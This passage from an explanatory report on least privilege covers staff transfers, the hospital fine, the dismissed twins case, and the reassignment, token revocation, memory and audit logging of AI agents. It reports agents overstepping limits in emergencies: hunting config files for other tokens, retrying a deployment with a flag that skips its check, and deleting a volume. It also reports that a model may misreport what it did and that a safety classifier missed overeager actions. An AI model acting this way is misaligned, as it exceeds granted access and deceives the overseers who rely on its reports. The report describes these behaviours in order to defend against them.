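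A proxy can serve both people and automation, so Ana and the on-call agent could use the same one. It could let either of them list running queries immediately, require approval to delete anything, and spread restarts over time so that a mistake reaches only a few machines before someone notices. This is the enforcement point from the previous section, applied to engineers as well. Google acknowledges that the proxy costs money to maintain, that its policy can contain mistakes, that an intruder may try to take it over, and that production becomes hard to manage if it fails. Google runs several copies, and has the proxy act under the client's identity so that it has little power of its own.

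For its most critical services, Google requires a colleague's approval even in an emergency, except when the normal access routes no longer work. For those lockouts, Google keeps login keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session when anyone uses them. Barrett and colleagues add that only the team that keeps the service running should have this emergency access, and should test it regularly.

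### Should an agent ever hold emergency access?

The main argument for giving an agent emergency access without human approval is speed. Pinto found that a database lock can be gone before a person looks at it. At night, everyone who could respond may be asleep, and tired engineers make typing errors. Approval may add little if the person who wakes up accepts whatever the screen shows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) lists two ways to provide the extra access without a person present: automatic elevation under a written policy, and "envelopes" of permissions that someone has authorized in advance.

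One argument against giving agents emergency access is that emergencies are when they are most likely to overreach, as the ToolPrivBench results suggest. Anthropic reports similar cases on real systems from its internal incident log. One agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another saw a deployment fail its preliminary check and tried again with an option that skips the check. Nothing would stop an agent that can bypass the access system from doing such things, and an outsider could try to persuade it that an emergency exists. The threat of discipline, which deters employees from abusing emergency access, doesn't deter a program. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential the company never issued, however capable the agent becomes. That holds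 only if the credential isn't stored in a file the agent can read.

A classifier wouldn't make the bypass safe either. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

Whether the agent should have emergency access depends on what the access includes. Suppose the booking company has four emergencies a year, waiting for Ana adds 20 minutes to each, and each minute costs €200. Giving the agent emergency access would save €16,000 a year. If the access lets the agent delete the production database, and each wrong deletion costs €2 million, one wrong deletion in every 500 emergencies would cancel the saving. To be 95% confident that the agent errs less often than that, the company would need about 1,500 realistic trials with no wrong deletions. If the worst the agent can do is a needless restart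 that costs €20,000, it would take one in every five emergencies to cancel the saving.

Ana should therefore authorise the agent in advance to take a few emergency actions, such as ending a blocking query, but only when the monitoring system confirms the fault. Only people should be able to bypass the access system. The key for doing so can stay on a hardware device in the office safe, provided that a colleague must agree before anyone takes it out and that every use is reviewed (see "Finding unauthorised use of sensitive records in access logs"). If the access system locks everyone out at three in the morning, the clinics will have to wait until someone reaches the office.

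## Updating access lists when staff move or leave

Temporary access expires automatically, but the permissions in Ana's row of the access matrix stay until somebody changes them. Somebody should update the matrix when a person joins the company, changes jobs within it, or leaves.

A new staff member starts with no permissions, and the company grants the ones the job needs. The usual mistake is to copy a colleague's access, including permissions the colleague should have lost. When someone leaves, the company should remove all their permissions and may have to do so within minutes, but nobody has to decide which ones to keep. Someone who changes jobs within the company keeps some permissions, loses others and gains new ones, so somebody has to understand both jobs.

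Access lists become outdated when staff move because people notice missing access and overlook extra access. If Ana lacks a permission she needs for her new job, she or her new manager will ask for it that day because she can't work without it. If she still has one from her old job, nothing fails. Her old team has no reason to ask for its removal, her new team may not know about it, and Ana may want to keep it in case former colleagues need help. The result is privilege creep, the build-up of permissions left over from earlier roles or tasks. UpGuard's *PS-5*, a guide from a security vendor, calls moves the "often-overlooked middle" between hiring and termination. That is an opinion, not a measurement, but the incentives make it plausible.

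### How leftover permissions add up

The access matrix covered only five resources, but suppose Ana holds 30 permissions across all the company's systems and needs every one. She then moves to the team that sets up new clinics, where her job needs 25 permissions. She already has 10 of them. To update her access correctly, the company removes 20 permissions and adds 15, leaving her with 25. If it only adds the new ones, she ends up with 45.

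The table assumes that she moves twice more, and that each new job again needs 25 permissions, 15 of which she has never held.

| Moves without removals | Permissions held | Needed | Left over | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| **1** | 45 | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| **2** | 60 | 25 | 35 | 58% |
| **3** | 75 | 25 | 50 | 67% |

If Ana uses exactly what she needs, the last column is the permission gap described earlier.

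The count leaves out what a person can do by combining old and new permissions. Suppose engineers may request an export of customer records and the clinic team may approve one. After the first careless move, Ana can do both. Unless the system checks that the requester and the approver are different people, she can export the records alone, which neither job was meant to allow.

### The transfer procedure

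Let *O* be the set of permissions Ana holds before the move and *N* the set she needs for her new job. The symbol \ means "in the first set but not in the second".

revoke = *O* \ *N* (20 permissions)

add = *N* \ *O* (15 permissions)

keep = *O* ∩ *N* (10 permissions)

The company can then carry out the move in six steps:

1. **List what she holds.** Take *O* from the systems themselves. The description of her old role won't include a permission that somebody gave her during an outage two years ago.
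2. **List what she needs.** Take *N* from the new job. Copying the row of someone already on the team would bring in that person's leftovers.
3. **Revoke** everything in *O* \ *N*, apart from any access she needs for the handover.
4. **Add** everything in *N* \ *O*.
5. **Set an end date** on the handover access, in the system that enforces it. A reminder in somebody's calendar is easy to dismiss.
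6. **Confirm** the change in each system.

Suppose Ana's successor needs her help for two weeks, so Ana keeps her permissions to read the production database and to roll back a release. She has 27 permissions during the handover and 25 afterwards.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential so that it stops working everywhere. Confirming this takes the most work, because a permission can exist in several places. The company's central directory may show that Ana is no longer an engineer while her name is still on the database's own access list. A token she obtained before the move may keep working until it expires. She also still knows any password her old team shared, so the team has to change it. The surest check is to try an operation that should now fail.

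Role-based rules shorten the job because swapping one role for another changes most of the row at once. But if an administrator assigns the new role and forgets to remove the old one, Ana still ends up with 45 permissions. An attribute-based rule that uses the department in her personnel record would add the new permissions and remove the old ones automatically, if somebody updates the record. Neither kind of rule removes a permission that somebody granted to her by name.

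### What NIST requires

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, though many other organizations use it too. Its control AC-2 covers account management, PS-4 covers termination and PS-5 covers transfer. The catalogue lets each organization set its own time limits. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has set several of them.

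AC-2 requires an organization to decide which types of account it allows, assign account managers, set the conditions for role membership, and specify who may use each account and with which permissions, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AC-2*. Tenable's *NIST 800-53*, which gives the previous edition's wording, adds that somebody must tell the account managers when a user leaves, transfers, or has a change in need to know. Open Security Architecture's comparison shows that the 2020 edition put a time limit on that notice and required organizations to align account management with their termination and transfer processes. This alignment matters because the personnel department usually hears of a move before anyone who runs a database does. For systems of moderate or high impact, STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists an extra control under which software can send the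 notice.

When someone transfers, Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)* requires the organization to confirm whether the person still needs their current access, start the transfer actions within 24 hours, change the access to match the new need, and notify the staff who control access within 24 hours. It sets no deadline for changing the access, so the booking company could open a ticket on the day Ana moves, leave her old permissions in place for months, and still claim to have met both deadlines.

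The rule for leavers is stricter. Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* lists FedRAMP's limit for disabling access as four hours. The organization must also revoke the person's credentials, hold an exit interview, recover its property, and keep its own access to whatever the person controlled. If only Ana can log in to the service that manages the company's web addresses, disabling her account first could lock everyone out. Under a related control in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security*, outside providers must report when staff who hold the organization's credentials move or leave. FedRAMP has proposed revising its personnel security guidance for its 2026 rules, so the hour limits may change.

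Two Texas universities differ on who is responsible for old permissions when someone transfers. TAMU-CC's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* has the hiring manager request the new rights and the former manager end the old ones. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns the review to the resource's owner, the former manager "and/or" the new one, so each can assume that another is doing it. TAMU-CC's rule is clearer, but the former manager still gains nothing by following it. The booking company could put pressure on the former manager by listing both sets of changes on one ticket and granting the 15 additions only after the former manager has dealt with the 20 removals. Ana's new manager, who is waiting for her to start work, would then press for the removals too.

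In a company this small, Ana probably manages most of the accounts herself. Somebody else should update her access when she moves, or she will be deciding which of her own permissions to keep.

### Whether reviews catch what moves miss

An access review is a periodic check of people's permissions in which a reviewer confirms or removes each one. AC-2 requires organizations to review accounts at an interval they choose, and NIST lists the review of users' privileges separately under least privilege.

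The Missouri Office of Administration's *Maintaining User Accounts* describes two ways to organize such a review, by application or across the whole system. In a review by application, the reviewer checks each application's access list. This works well for finding out who can read patients' records, but it shows only a small part of Ana's access. If one application handles export requests and another handles approvals, both of her permissions may look reasonable. In a review across the whole system, the reviewer can check all of her permissions together and see that she can both request and approve exports. The Missouri document allows systems staff, internal auditors or outside auditors to do either kind. Auditors are more independent but less likely to know what an obscure permission is for.

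Security staff worry that reviewers will rubber-stamp access lists, approving entries without checking them. The studies in the previous section suggest that people approve requests more readily as they pile up, but the participants were judging commands and code changes, so the findings may not apply to access reviews. A reviewer of permissions is under less pressure because nobody's task is waiting for the answer. They may still lean towards approval, though, because removing a needed permission brings a complaint, while keeping an unneeded one usually goes unnoticed.

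A company can measure how many errors its own reviews miss by planting some. Suppose the booking company has grown to 40 people with 45 permissions each, which gives the reviewer 1,800 entries. At ten seconds each, the review takes five hours. Before it starts, a colleague adds 20 false entries to the review sheet, such as a receptionist who can delete backups. These entries grant no actual access. If the reviewer rejects five of them, the review catches about 25% of obvious errors and probably fewer of the subtle ones. At that rate, it would miss 15 of Ana's 20 leftover permissions.

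Four quarterly reviews would leave about six of the 20 entries if each caught a random 25% of those remaining. They will probably leave more, because a reviewer who approved an entry when they didn't recognize its name is likely to approve it again next quarter.

The company could instead show the reviewer only the entries that fall outside each person's current role. For Ana, that means 20 entries rather than 45, and the reviewer can ask a specific question about each one, such as why someone who sets up clinics can start a release. This works only if the role's own list is right. Even if a quarterly review caught everything, a permission left behind on a random day would last about six weeks on average, so reviews are a poor substitute for updating access properly when someone moves.

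### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Access logs can show which permissions people use, so reviewers have to guess less. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this method for AI agents, and it works the same way for staff. An AWS tool reads the log of past requests and drafts a policy that covers the access it finds. The company then repeats the check every quarter and removes permissions that are no longer needed. AWS offers this as guidance for its own products and gives no trial results.

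The main risk, as with the yearly backup mentioned earlier, is removing a permission that people rarely use but sometimes need urgently. If the need arises at random, *r* times a year on average, the chance that a log covering *T* years contains no use of the permission is

P(no use) = e^(−*rT*)

For a need that arises once a year on average:

| Length of log | Chance that it shows no use |
|---|---|
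| **3 months** | 78% |
| **1 year** | 37% |
| **3 years** | 5% |

A full year of logs would therefore miss the permission more than a third of the time, and the company would discover the mistake during an outage. Tasks that follow a calendar are easier to catch, because a log covering slightly more than a year will always include an annual task.

NIST makes an exception for some of these cases. According to STIGViewer, "accounts of last resort", which people use for special tasks or when the network is down, are exempt from automatic disabling. Such exceptions could conceal privilege creep, so each one should have a named owner. If engineers also restore a backup every six months as an exercise, their use of the permission appears in the logs and the company finds out whether the backup works. The company could also replace the standing permission with eligibility for temporary access, as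 Google does.

Relying on usage data can also lead to keeping the wrong permissions. Suppose Ana changes jobs and nobody removes her old permissions. Three months later, she holds the 25 permissions she needs and 20 from her old job. She has used 22 of the 25, and she has used 4 of the old 20 because former colleagues keep asking for favours. Removing everything unused leaves her with 26. That total is close to the 25 she needs, but it includes four permissions she shouldn't have and lacks three that she will need. Comparing the remaining permissions with her new role would reveal all seven errors.

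When Ana needs one of the three missing permissions, she will get an error and ask for access. AWS warns against expanding permissions in response to errors without investigating, because such grants pile up and nobody revokes them. If the administrator responds to her request by restoring the old role, that will undo the removal.

### The Barreiro hospital

In 2018, Portugal's data protection regulator, the CNPD, fined the Barreiro-Montijo hospital near Lisbon €400,000. The hospital had 296 doctors but 985 accounts with a doctor's access to medical records. *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, divides the fine into €300,000 for giving staff indiscriminate access to patients' data and €100,000 for inadequate security measures. The faults included a lack of internal rules for creating and deleting accounts.

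Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* reports that the CNPD had not published its decision in this case and that the details came from press reports. Every version gives the same two account figures, but the dates differ. Inside Privacy dates the fine to 17 July, whereas Garrigues puts the inspection in that month and says the decision came after it. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *400 000 euros d'amende pour un hôpital portugais* (2018) reported that the hospital appealed, so the regulator's decision may not have been final.

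If each doctor needed one account, at least 689 were surplus. Some may have belonged to doctors who had left, but departures are unlikely to explain them all. Inside Privacy reports that psychologists, dietitians and other staff accessed patient data through false profiles, and datenschutz notizen, a German privacy site, reports that at least nine social workers had access to clinical data. These staff may have received doctors' accounts because the system had no suitable role for them. Promptly deleting the accounts of staff who leave wouldn't have fixed that.

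The hospital could have found the surplus accounts by comparing its accounts with its staff list, without reviewing any permissions. It would have had to compare names as well as totals, because the totals would still match if ten former doctors had kept their accounts while ten new doctors shared logins. Andersen, another law firm, reports that the regulator also faulted the hospital for having no process to test its security measures regularly. Comparing accounts with the payroll each month would have been an easy way to start one.

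The larger part of the fine was for letting doctors of any specialty open any patient's file. The transfer procedure cannot fix this, because it matches each person's access to their role but does not change what the role allows. If a cardiologist had moved to another department, *O* and *N* would have been identical, and there would have been nothing to revoke.

### The dismissed twins

Opexus, a contractor in Washington, supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and held data for some of them. On 18 February 2025 it dismissed two employees, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives this timeline, in which all times are approximate:

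| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **4:50 p.m.** | The company disables Sohaib's Windows account and his remote connection |
| **4:55 p.m.** | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| **4:56 p.m.** | Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database, then deletes it |
| **4:58 p.m.** | He deletes a production database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| **4:59 p.m.** | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
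| **5:52 p.m.** | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| **6:22 p.m.** | He starts copying about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

An indictment contains only allegations, but Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has tried to withdraw his plea.

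The company cut off Sohaib's access within minutes, but Sims writes that it forgot about Muneeb. The indictment doesn't explain why Muneeb's access still worked, and says only that he told his brother he was still connected. Nobody may have disabled his account, or his connection may have stayed open after somebody did. A checklist covering both brothers would have prevented the first problem. To prevent the second, an administrator would also have had to end Muneeb's open sessions. Trying to use each brother's access, the last step of the transfer procedure, would have exposed either problem.

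FedRAMP's four-hour limit would have been far too long here, since Muneeb deleted the first database about six minutes after the dismissal and the last about an hour after it. NIST's commentary, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, notes that organizations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling people they are losing their jobs. STIGViewer lists a control for quickly disabling the accounts of high-risk people, in coordination with administrators, lawyers and the personnel department.

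If a company disables an account before telling the employee about the dismissal, an honest employee may learn of it from a failed login and can't hand over unfinished work. The company should accept these drawbacks when the employee can delete production databases. When an employee resigns and works out a month's notice, the company can treat the notice period as a move to a smaller job, removing the most dangerous permissions at once and keeping those needed for the handover.

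Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even though the company had mistakenly left Muneeb's account open. He deleted a database roughly every 35 seconds. He could have destroyed much less if deletion had required a colleague's approval, as in Google's proxy, or had taken effect only after a delay, as at Railway.

Closing the account would not have recovered the equipment he still had. The files he copied were already on the laptop, and three days later an accomplice wiped it by reinstalling the operating system. He also still had an identity card issued by a government agency, and he took it with him when he drove to Texas on 24 February. PS-4 requires organizations to recover such property, but he was dismissed online, so the laptop could not be collected on the spot.

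One of the crimes came before the dismissal. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib on 1 February for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib found it in plain text in the commission's database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Sohaib was still an employee with a working account, so no procedure for departing staff could have stopped him. The company could have avoided storing readable passwords, refused him access to that table, or noticed the query in its logs.

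## Updating access lists when an AI agent is reassigned

When an employee changes jobs, the personnel department records the move, which can start the transfer procedure. An AI agent has no personnel record, so somebody can give it a different job by editing its instructions while its row in the access matrix stays the same.

Suppose the booking company has added a support agent that answers clinics' questions. It can read the customer-records table and send email to clinics. Its sponsor is Ben, who answers the phones. Ana then moves the agent to engineering, where it will investigate why some appointment reminders never arrive. It now needs the reminder service's log but no longer needs patients' records.

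For access control, an agent is reassigned whenever an event undermines the reasons someone approved its permissions. A new task is the obvious case, but the permissions should also be reviewed when the agent gets new tools, a new sponsor or a new underlying model, or when it is copied or retired.

### Events that reopen an agent's permissions

An agent's new task is often a small extension of its old one. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read role because the work seems to require only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wider write access than intended. For staff, a change of job title starts the procedure for updating access, but an agent has no job title. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially.

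New tools can make an old permission more dangerous. If the support agent can already read patients' records and gains a tool for posting in the company chat, it can show those records to everyone there, even though its access to them hasn't changed. A supplier may also add functions to an existing tool, so that a tool that could only search support tickets can now close them. Ana would miss both changes if she checked only whether the agent's job had changed.

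When an agent's sponsor changes, the agent's work and access stay the same, but the person who could judge whether it needs that access is gone. Staff procedures update the departing sponsor's own permissions but may not include a review of the agents that person sponsored.

When an agent gets a new model, its name, task and permissions stay the same, but its behaviour can change a great deal, as the wide differences between models in ToolPrivBench suggest. The company should repeat its tests before giving the new model the most dangerous permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends recording the model's version, which helps when a supplier updates a model without renaming it.

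Staff procedures don't cover an agent that runs as several copies, because employees can't be copied. If 20 copies of the support agent share one identity, Ana can't cut off a faulty copy without cutting off the other 19. The coalition suggests giving each running copy that handles sensitive data its own identity. Microsoft's directory creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and an administrator can disable a single identity or the whole blueprint. However, in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so a permission granted for one of them applies to all of them.

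It is easy to forget to retire an idle agent because there are no salary payments to remind anyone it exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the term "retirement debt" for the buildup of agents that outlive their use but keep their permissions and credentials, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Microsoft is testing a policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The policy could miss a forgotten agent that is still scheduled to run every night.

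### What the inventory should record

To notice any of these events, the company needs a list of its agents with enough detail to show what has changed. The support agent's entry might look like this before its move:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Identity** | support-agent-1, one running copy |
| **Sponsor** | Ben, with his manager as deputy |
| **Purpose** | answer clinics' questions about their bookings |
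| **Permissions** | read the customer-records table, send email to clinics |
| **Credentials** | short-lived tokens from the authorization server, one key for the email service |
| **Model and tools** | model version, record search, email |
| **Expiry date** | 30 June |

The entry should list where each credential is stored, but not the credential itself. Otherwise, an attacker who got into the inventory would have every credential.

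In their paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or depend on its task. The coalition proposes keeping one identity for the agent's whole life and attaching changeable details, such as its tools and current task. That seems right, because changing the agent's identity with each job would make it harder to connect its work in support with its work in engineering.

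The expiry date has to end the agent's access, not just prompt a reminder. In Microsoft's system, a company can grant an agent an "access package", a bundle of permissions with an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can request an extension, which may need a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, so an oversight doesn't leave permissions in place as it did with Ana's. However, the support agent may stop working because Ben is on holiday, which is one reason to name a deputy. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly to an agent, outside a package, lack these expiry and approval controls.

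### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft requires a company to name at least one sponsor when it creates an agent identity. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and can request access for it, but can't change its settings or credentials. Owners, who are usually technical staff, manage those, though the company doesn't have to appoint any. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (Entra Diff, 2026) records a September 2026 correction clarifying that a sponsor who disables an agent can't enable it again. A sponsor who sees the agent sending strange emails can therefore still stop it immediately, and an owner or administrator can restart it if the sponsor was wrong.

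Microsoft's documents disagree about whether sponsorship of an agent transfers automatically when its sponsor leaves. The overview says that it does, and that the sponsor's manager takes over. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the same but adds that the transfer happens without notice unless the company has set up notifications, so the manager may not know about it while the agent keeps its old permissions. The more detailed instructions describe the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to the company's workflow for staff who move or leave, and the task works only if the directory lists a manager for the departing person.

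Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's products, points out this conflict with an example. A finance manager builds an agent in March. Her own manager leaves in June, nobody fills in a replacement, and she leaves in September. On Simform's reading, the agent keeps running under a former employee's name. Simform has services to sell, but the conflict is plain in Microsoft's own pages. A company can test which version is true for its own directory by making a dummy account the sponsor of a harmless agent and then removing the account.

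The overview describes sponsorship transferring automatically only when a sponsor leaves the organization. If Ana sponsors the deployment agent and moves to the team that sets up clinics, she may remain its sponsor. Because a sponsor can request access for an agent, a leftover sponsorship is a form of privilege creep. Microsoft offers separate workflow templates for sponsors who leave and those who change roles, and the company needs both.

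A group can also act as sponsor, so the agent still has one if a member resigns. But each member may assume that another is watching the agent. If the directory fills the group by a rule, such as "everyone in support", a change can take up to 24 hours to affect who may act as sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

All this assumes that the agent has its own identity. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. If the support agent had used Ben's login, closing his account would stop the agent from working, so the support team would have a reason to keep the account open after he left the company.

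A transfer of sponsorship should therefore start a review. The new sponsor would confirm the agent's purpose and permissions by a set date, and the system would suspend the agent if nobody did. Entra Diff reports that Microsoft is also testing policies that prompt sponsors to reconfirm their agents periodically and require a minimum number of sponsors.

### Carrying the change to other systems with SCIM

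Updating the inventory has little effect if the database and the email service keep their own lists of accounts. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a 2015 standard for sending account changes from one system to another. The company's directory sends each service a message to create an account, change its details or group memberships, deactivate it or delete it.

When the support agent is reassigned, the directory could send the database a message to move the agent from the "support" group to "reminder faults", and send the email service a message to deactivate the agent's email account. If Ben left, another message could update the sponsor's name. Ana would make each change once, and every connected service would receive it.

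The 2015 standard defines records for users and groups but not for AI agents. It lets companies define new types of record and add fields, so an agent's record could include its sponsor, purpose and expiry date, but each receiving service would have to support the additions. A company could register agents as users instead, but a service might then treat them as staff.

SCIM also lets each service define "inactive". One service may close the agent's open connections, while another only blocks its next login. SCIM sends a change only after somebody has entered it, so if Ana changes the agent's instructions but forgets to update the inventory, SCIM sends no update.

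### Revoking the old access in order

The same sequence works for retirement and reassignment, except that a reassigned agent gets credentials for its new job at the end. If the move is planned, Ana should first let the agent finish its current task, because losing access halfway through can leave the work in a worse state than before.

1. **Stop new credentials.** The authorization server refuses to issue tokens with the old permissions. This comes first because a harness that loses its token will usually just request another. Rencore, which sells software for managing agents, warns about a "half-decommissioned" agent in Microsoft's system. Somebody has disabled the user account that gives the agent a mailbox, but its separate agent identity still works and can still obtain tokens.
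2. **Cancel live tokens.** The server marks the agent's existing tokens as revoked and tells the systems that accept them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that those systems subscribe to such notices. It allows a short grace period for work in progress, but prefers speed when the risk is high.
3. **Cut the authority passed to sub-agents.** Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories. One that the support agent started could therefore go on reading records after its parent had lost access. To cancel its token too, the server needs a record of which tokens came from which.
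4. **Remove stored secrets.** Deleting the agent's copy of the email key isn't enough, because other copies may exist. Ana has to disable the key at the email service. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent. If the billing program used the same key, disabling it would stop the invoices from going out, and Ana would be tempted to wait.
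5. **Test that the old access fails.** Ana tries the old token, a request for a new one, the email key and the sub-agent's token. All four should fail. For the database she should use a harmless read and repeat it from an account that still has permission, because a database that is down refuses everybody.

Microsoft advises companies to practise revoking access just as they test their software. A practice run with the support agent would show Ana whether the inventory had missed a key before she needed to disable it in a hurry.

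### Why a revoked token can keep working

A database can keep accepting an agent's self-contained token after the server has correctly revoked it. The token includes all the information the database needs: the agent's name, its permissions, the expiry time and the server's digital signature. The database checks the signature itself without contacting the server, which is fast and works even when the server is down. But revocation doesn't change the token or make its signature invalid, so the database accepts the token until it expires.

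Suppose each token lasts *L* seconds and the harness replaces it when it expires. If Ana revokes the support agent's access at a random moment, the old token keeps working for up to *L* seconds, or *L*/2 on average. If the agent can read one patient record per second, it could read an average of *L*/2 more records before the token expires.

| | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| **Longest delay** | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
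| **Average delay** | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| **Records it could read in the longest delay** | 3,600 | 300 |
| **Tokens issued per day** | 24 | 288 |

These delays apply only if the server has already stopped issuing credentials. If it still exchanged old tokens for new ones, a sub-agent could receive a one-hour token in the last minute before its parent's token expired, and access would last almost two hours.

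Short tokens make the agents depend more on the authorization server. If it fails, every agent with five-minute tokens stops within five minutes, possibly during an outage that the on-call agent is trying to repair. Many systems also accept tokens briefly after they expire, in case two machines' clocks disagree. A two-minute allowance hardly matters for a one-hour token but makes a five-minute token last 40% longer.

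The database can avoid the delay by checking every token with the server, but this adds a message to each request, and requests fail when the server does. It could instead keep a list of revoked tokens, which works as long as the revocation notices arrive. For the customer-records table, a simpler option for Ana is to use the token only to establish the agent's name and have the database look up that name in its own access list. Removing the agent from the list then blocks its next request.

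### Records the agent keeps in memory

None of these steps removes what the support agent has already stored. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and this one may have months of them, including patients' names and reasons for visiting. After it moves to engineering, it can't fetch more records, but an engineer without access to the customer-records table could ask it about a patient and get an answer from its notes. Text that an outsider planted in a support conversation might also make the agent reveal the same information.

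People who change jobs forget most of the details of their old work, and a company can hold them to a duty of confidentiality. But an agent's notes don't fade, and anyone who copies the agent may copy the notes too. The coalition gives the example of an analytics agent that accidentally reuses one customer's data in work for another.

The company could wipe the agent's memory. This is the simplest option to explain and check, as long as it covers everywhere the agent's history is stored, such as saved notes, old conversations, search indexes and backups. If the company has also trained the model on support conversations, deleting the notes won't remove what the model learned in training. Wiping also discards useful knowledge, such as the fact that one phone company often blocks the reminders.

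Filtering is meant to keep that knowledge by deleting only the sensitive notes. Suppose the agent has 5,000 notes, of which 1,000 contain patients' details, and a filter recognises 98% of those. Twenty remain, and Ana would have to read about 4,000 notes to find them. Some will be hard to recognise because they contain no name or number, such as a note about the only patient at a small clinic who asked for appointments around chemotherapy. A filter for patients' details would also miss a malicious instruction the agent had saved. Surapani and colleagues include memory entries among the sources a system should track when deciding whether text may prompt an action.

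The third choice is to retire the support agent and start a new instance for engineering, with an empty memory, its own identity and only the permissions its job needs. The log then records the two jobs under separate identities. This option works only if the new instance doesn't connect to the old one's store of notes, and the company still has to delete that store or block access to it. The new agent also starts knowing nothing about past faults.

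For an agent that has handled patients' records, starting a new instance is the safest of the three options, and Ben can replace some of the lost knowledge by writing a page of known faults for it to read. A filter keeps anything it fails to recognise as sensitive, but a new instance receives only what Ben has chosen, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should depend on permission. Filtering may be good enough when the notes contain nothing more sensitive than server names.

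If the company filters, it can also follow the coalition's suggestion to flag an agent as "tainted" by sensitive data and bar it from outside services until somebody clears the flag. This would stop the agent from emailing a patient's details to a stranger, but the engineer inside the company could still ask the agent for them.

### How many organizations have rules for this

Most organizations appear to have no formal rules for creating or removing agents' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports a survey in which 78% had no documented and formally adopted policy for either. The process was fully automated for 14%, partly automated for 41%, and manual for 27%. More than 16% didn't track the creation of new AI identities.

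The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) is based on 383 survey responses from IT and security professionals, collected in August and September 2025. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Most respondents counted service accounts, API keys and chatbots as "AI identities". The 78% therefore describes rules for a wide range of automated accounts, many of which may not belong to agents.

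Another survey by the alliance covered agents more directly, and its results suggest that companies take more care when setting up agents than when retiring them. While 59% clearly documented an agent's purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully.

Alger (2026) reports better figures in Security Magazine, from a survey in which 65% of organizations fully registered their AI identities in a formal system and only 6% didn't track them. Different respondents and definitions could explain much of the gap from the January survey's 16%. Both results can also be true, since a company can register every agent and still have no rule for removing one.

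Organizations can also be slow to revoke credentials. In the January survey, 24% took more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak. A stored key like the support agent's would have kept working throughout that delay, long after a five-minute token had expired.

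## What an audit log must record and how it is protected

If a leaked key keeps working for a day, the booking company has to rely on its records to find out what somebody did with it. It may have up to three records of anything its deployment agent does. The agent can describe its own work, the harness can keep a trace of what the model received and which tools it called, and the database can log the requests that reach it.

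### Three records of one action

The agent's own account doesn't prove what it did, because a model can write "I added the column and checked that nothing broke" whether or not it checked anything. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness writes every record and stores it where the agent can't change it. At PocketOS, the missing volume proved the deletion, and the agent's written confession added only a possible explanation of why it happened.

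Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logging system that stores only the action a model proposed, not its reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and that the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning text, investigators lose some leads but little that would prove what happened.

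The harness's trace is better evidence because ordinary code writes it as each call happens. It can prove what text the model received and which call followed, but not that the text justified the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. The trace also misses anything that bypasses the harness. If the agent writes a script that contacts the database an hour later, the trace contains the script but none of its requests.

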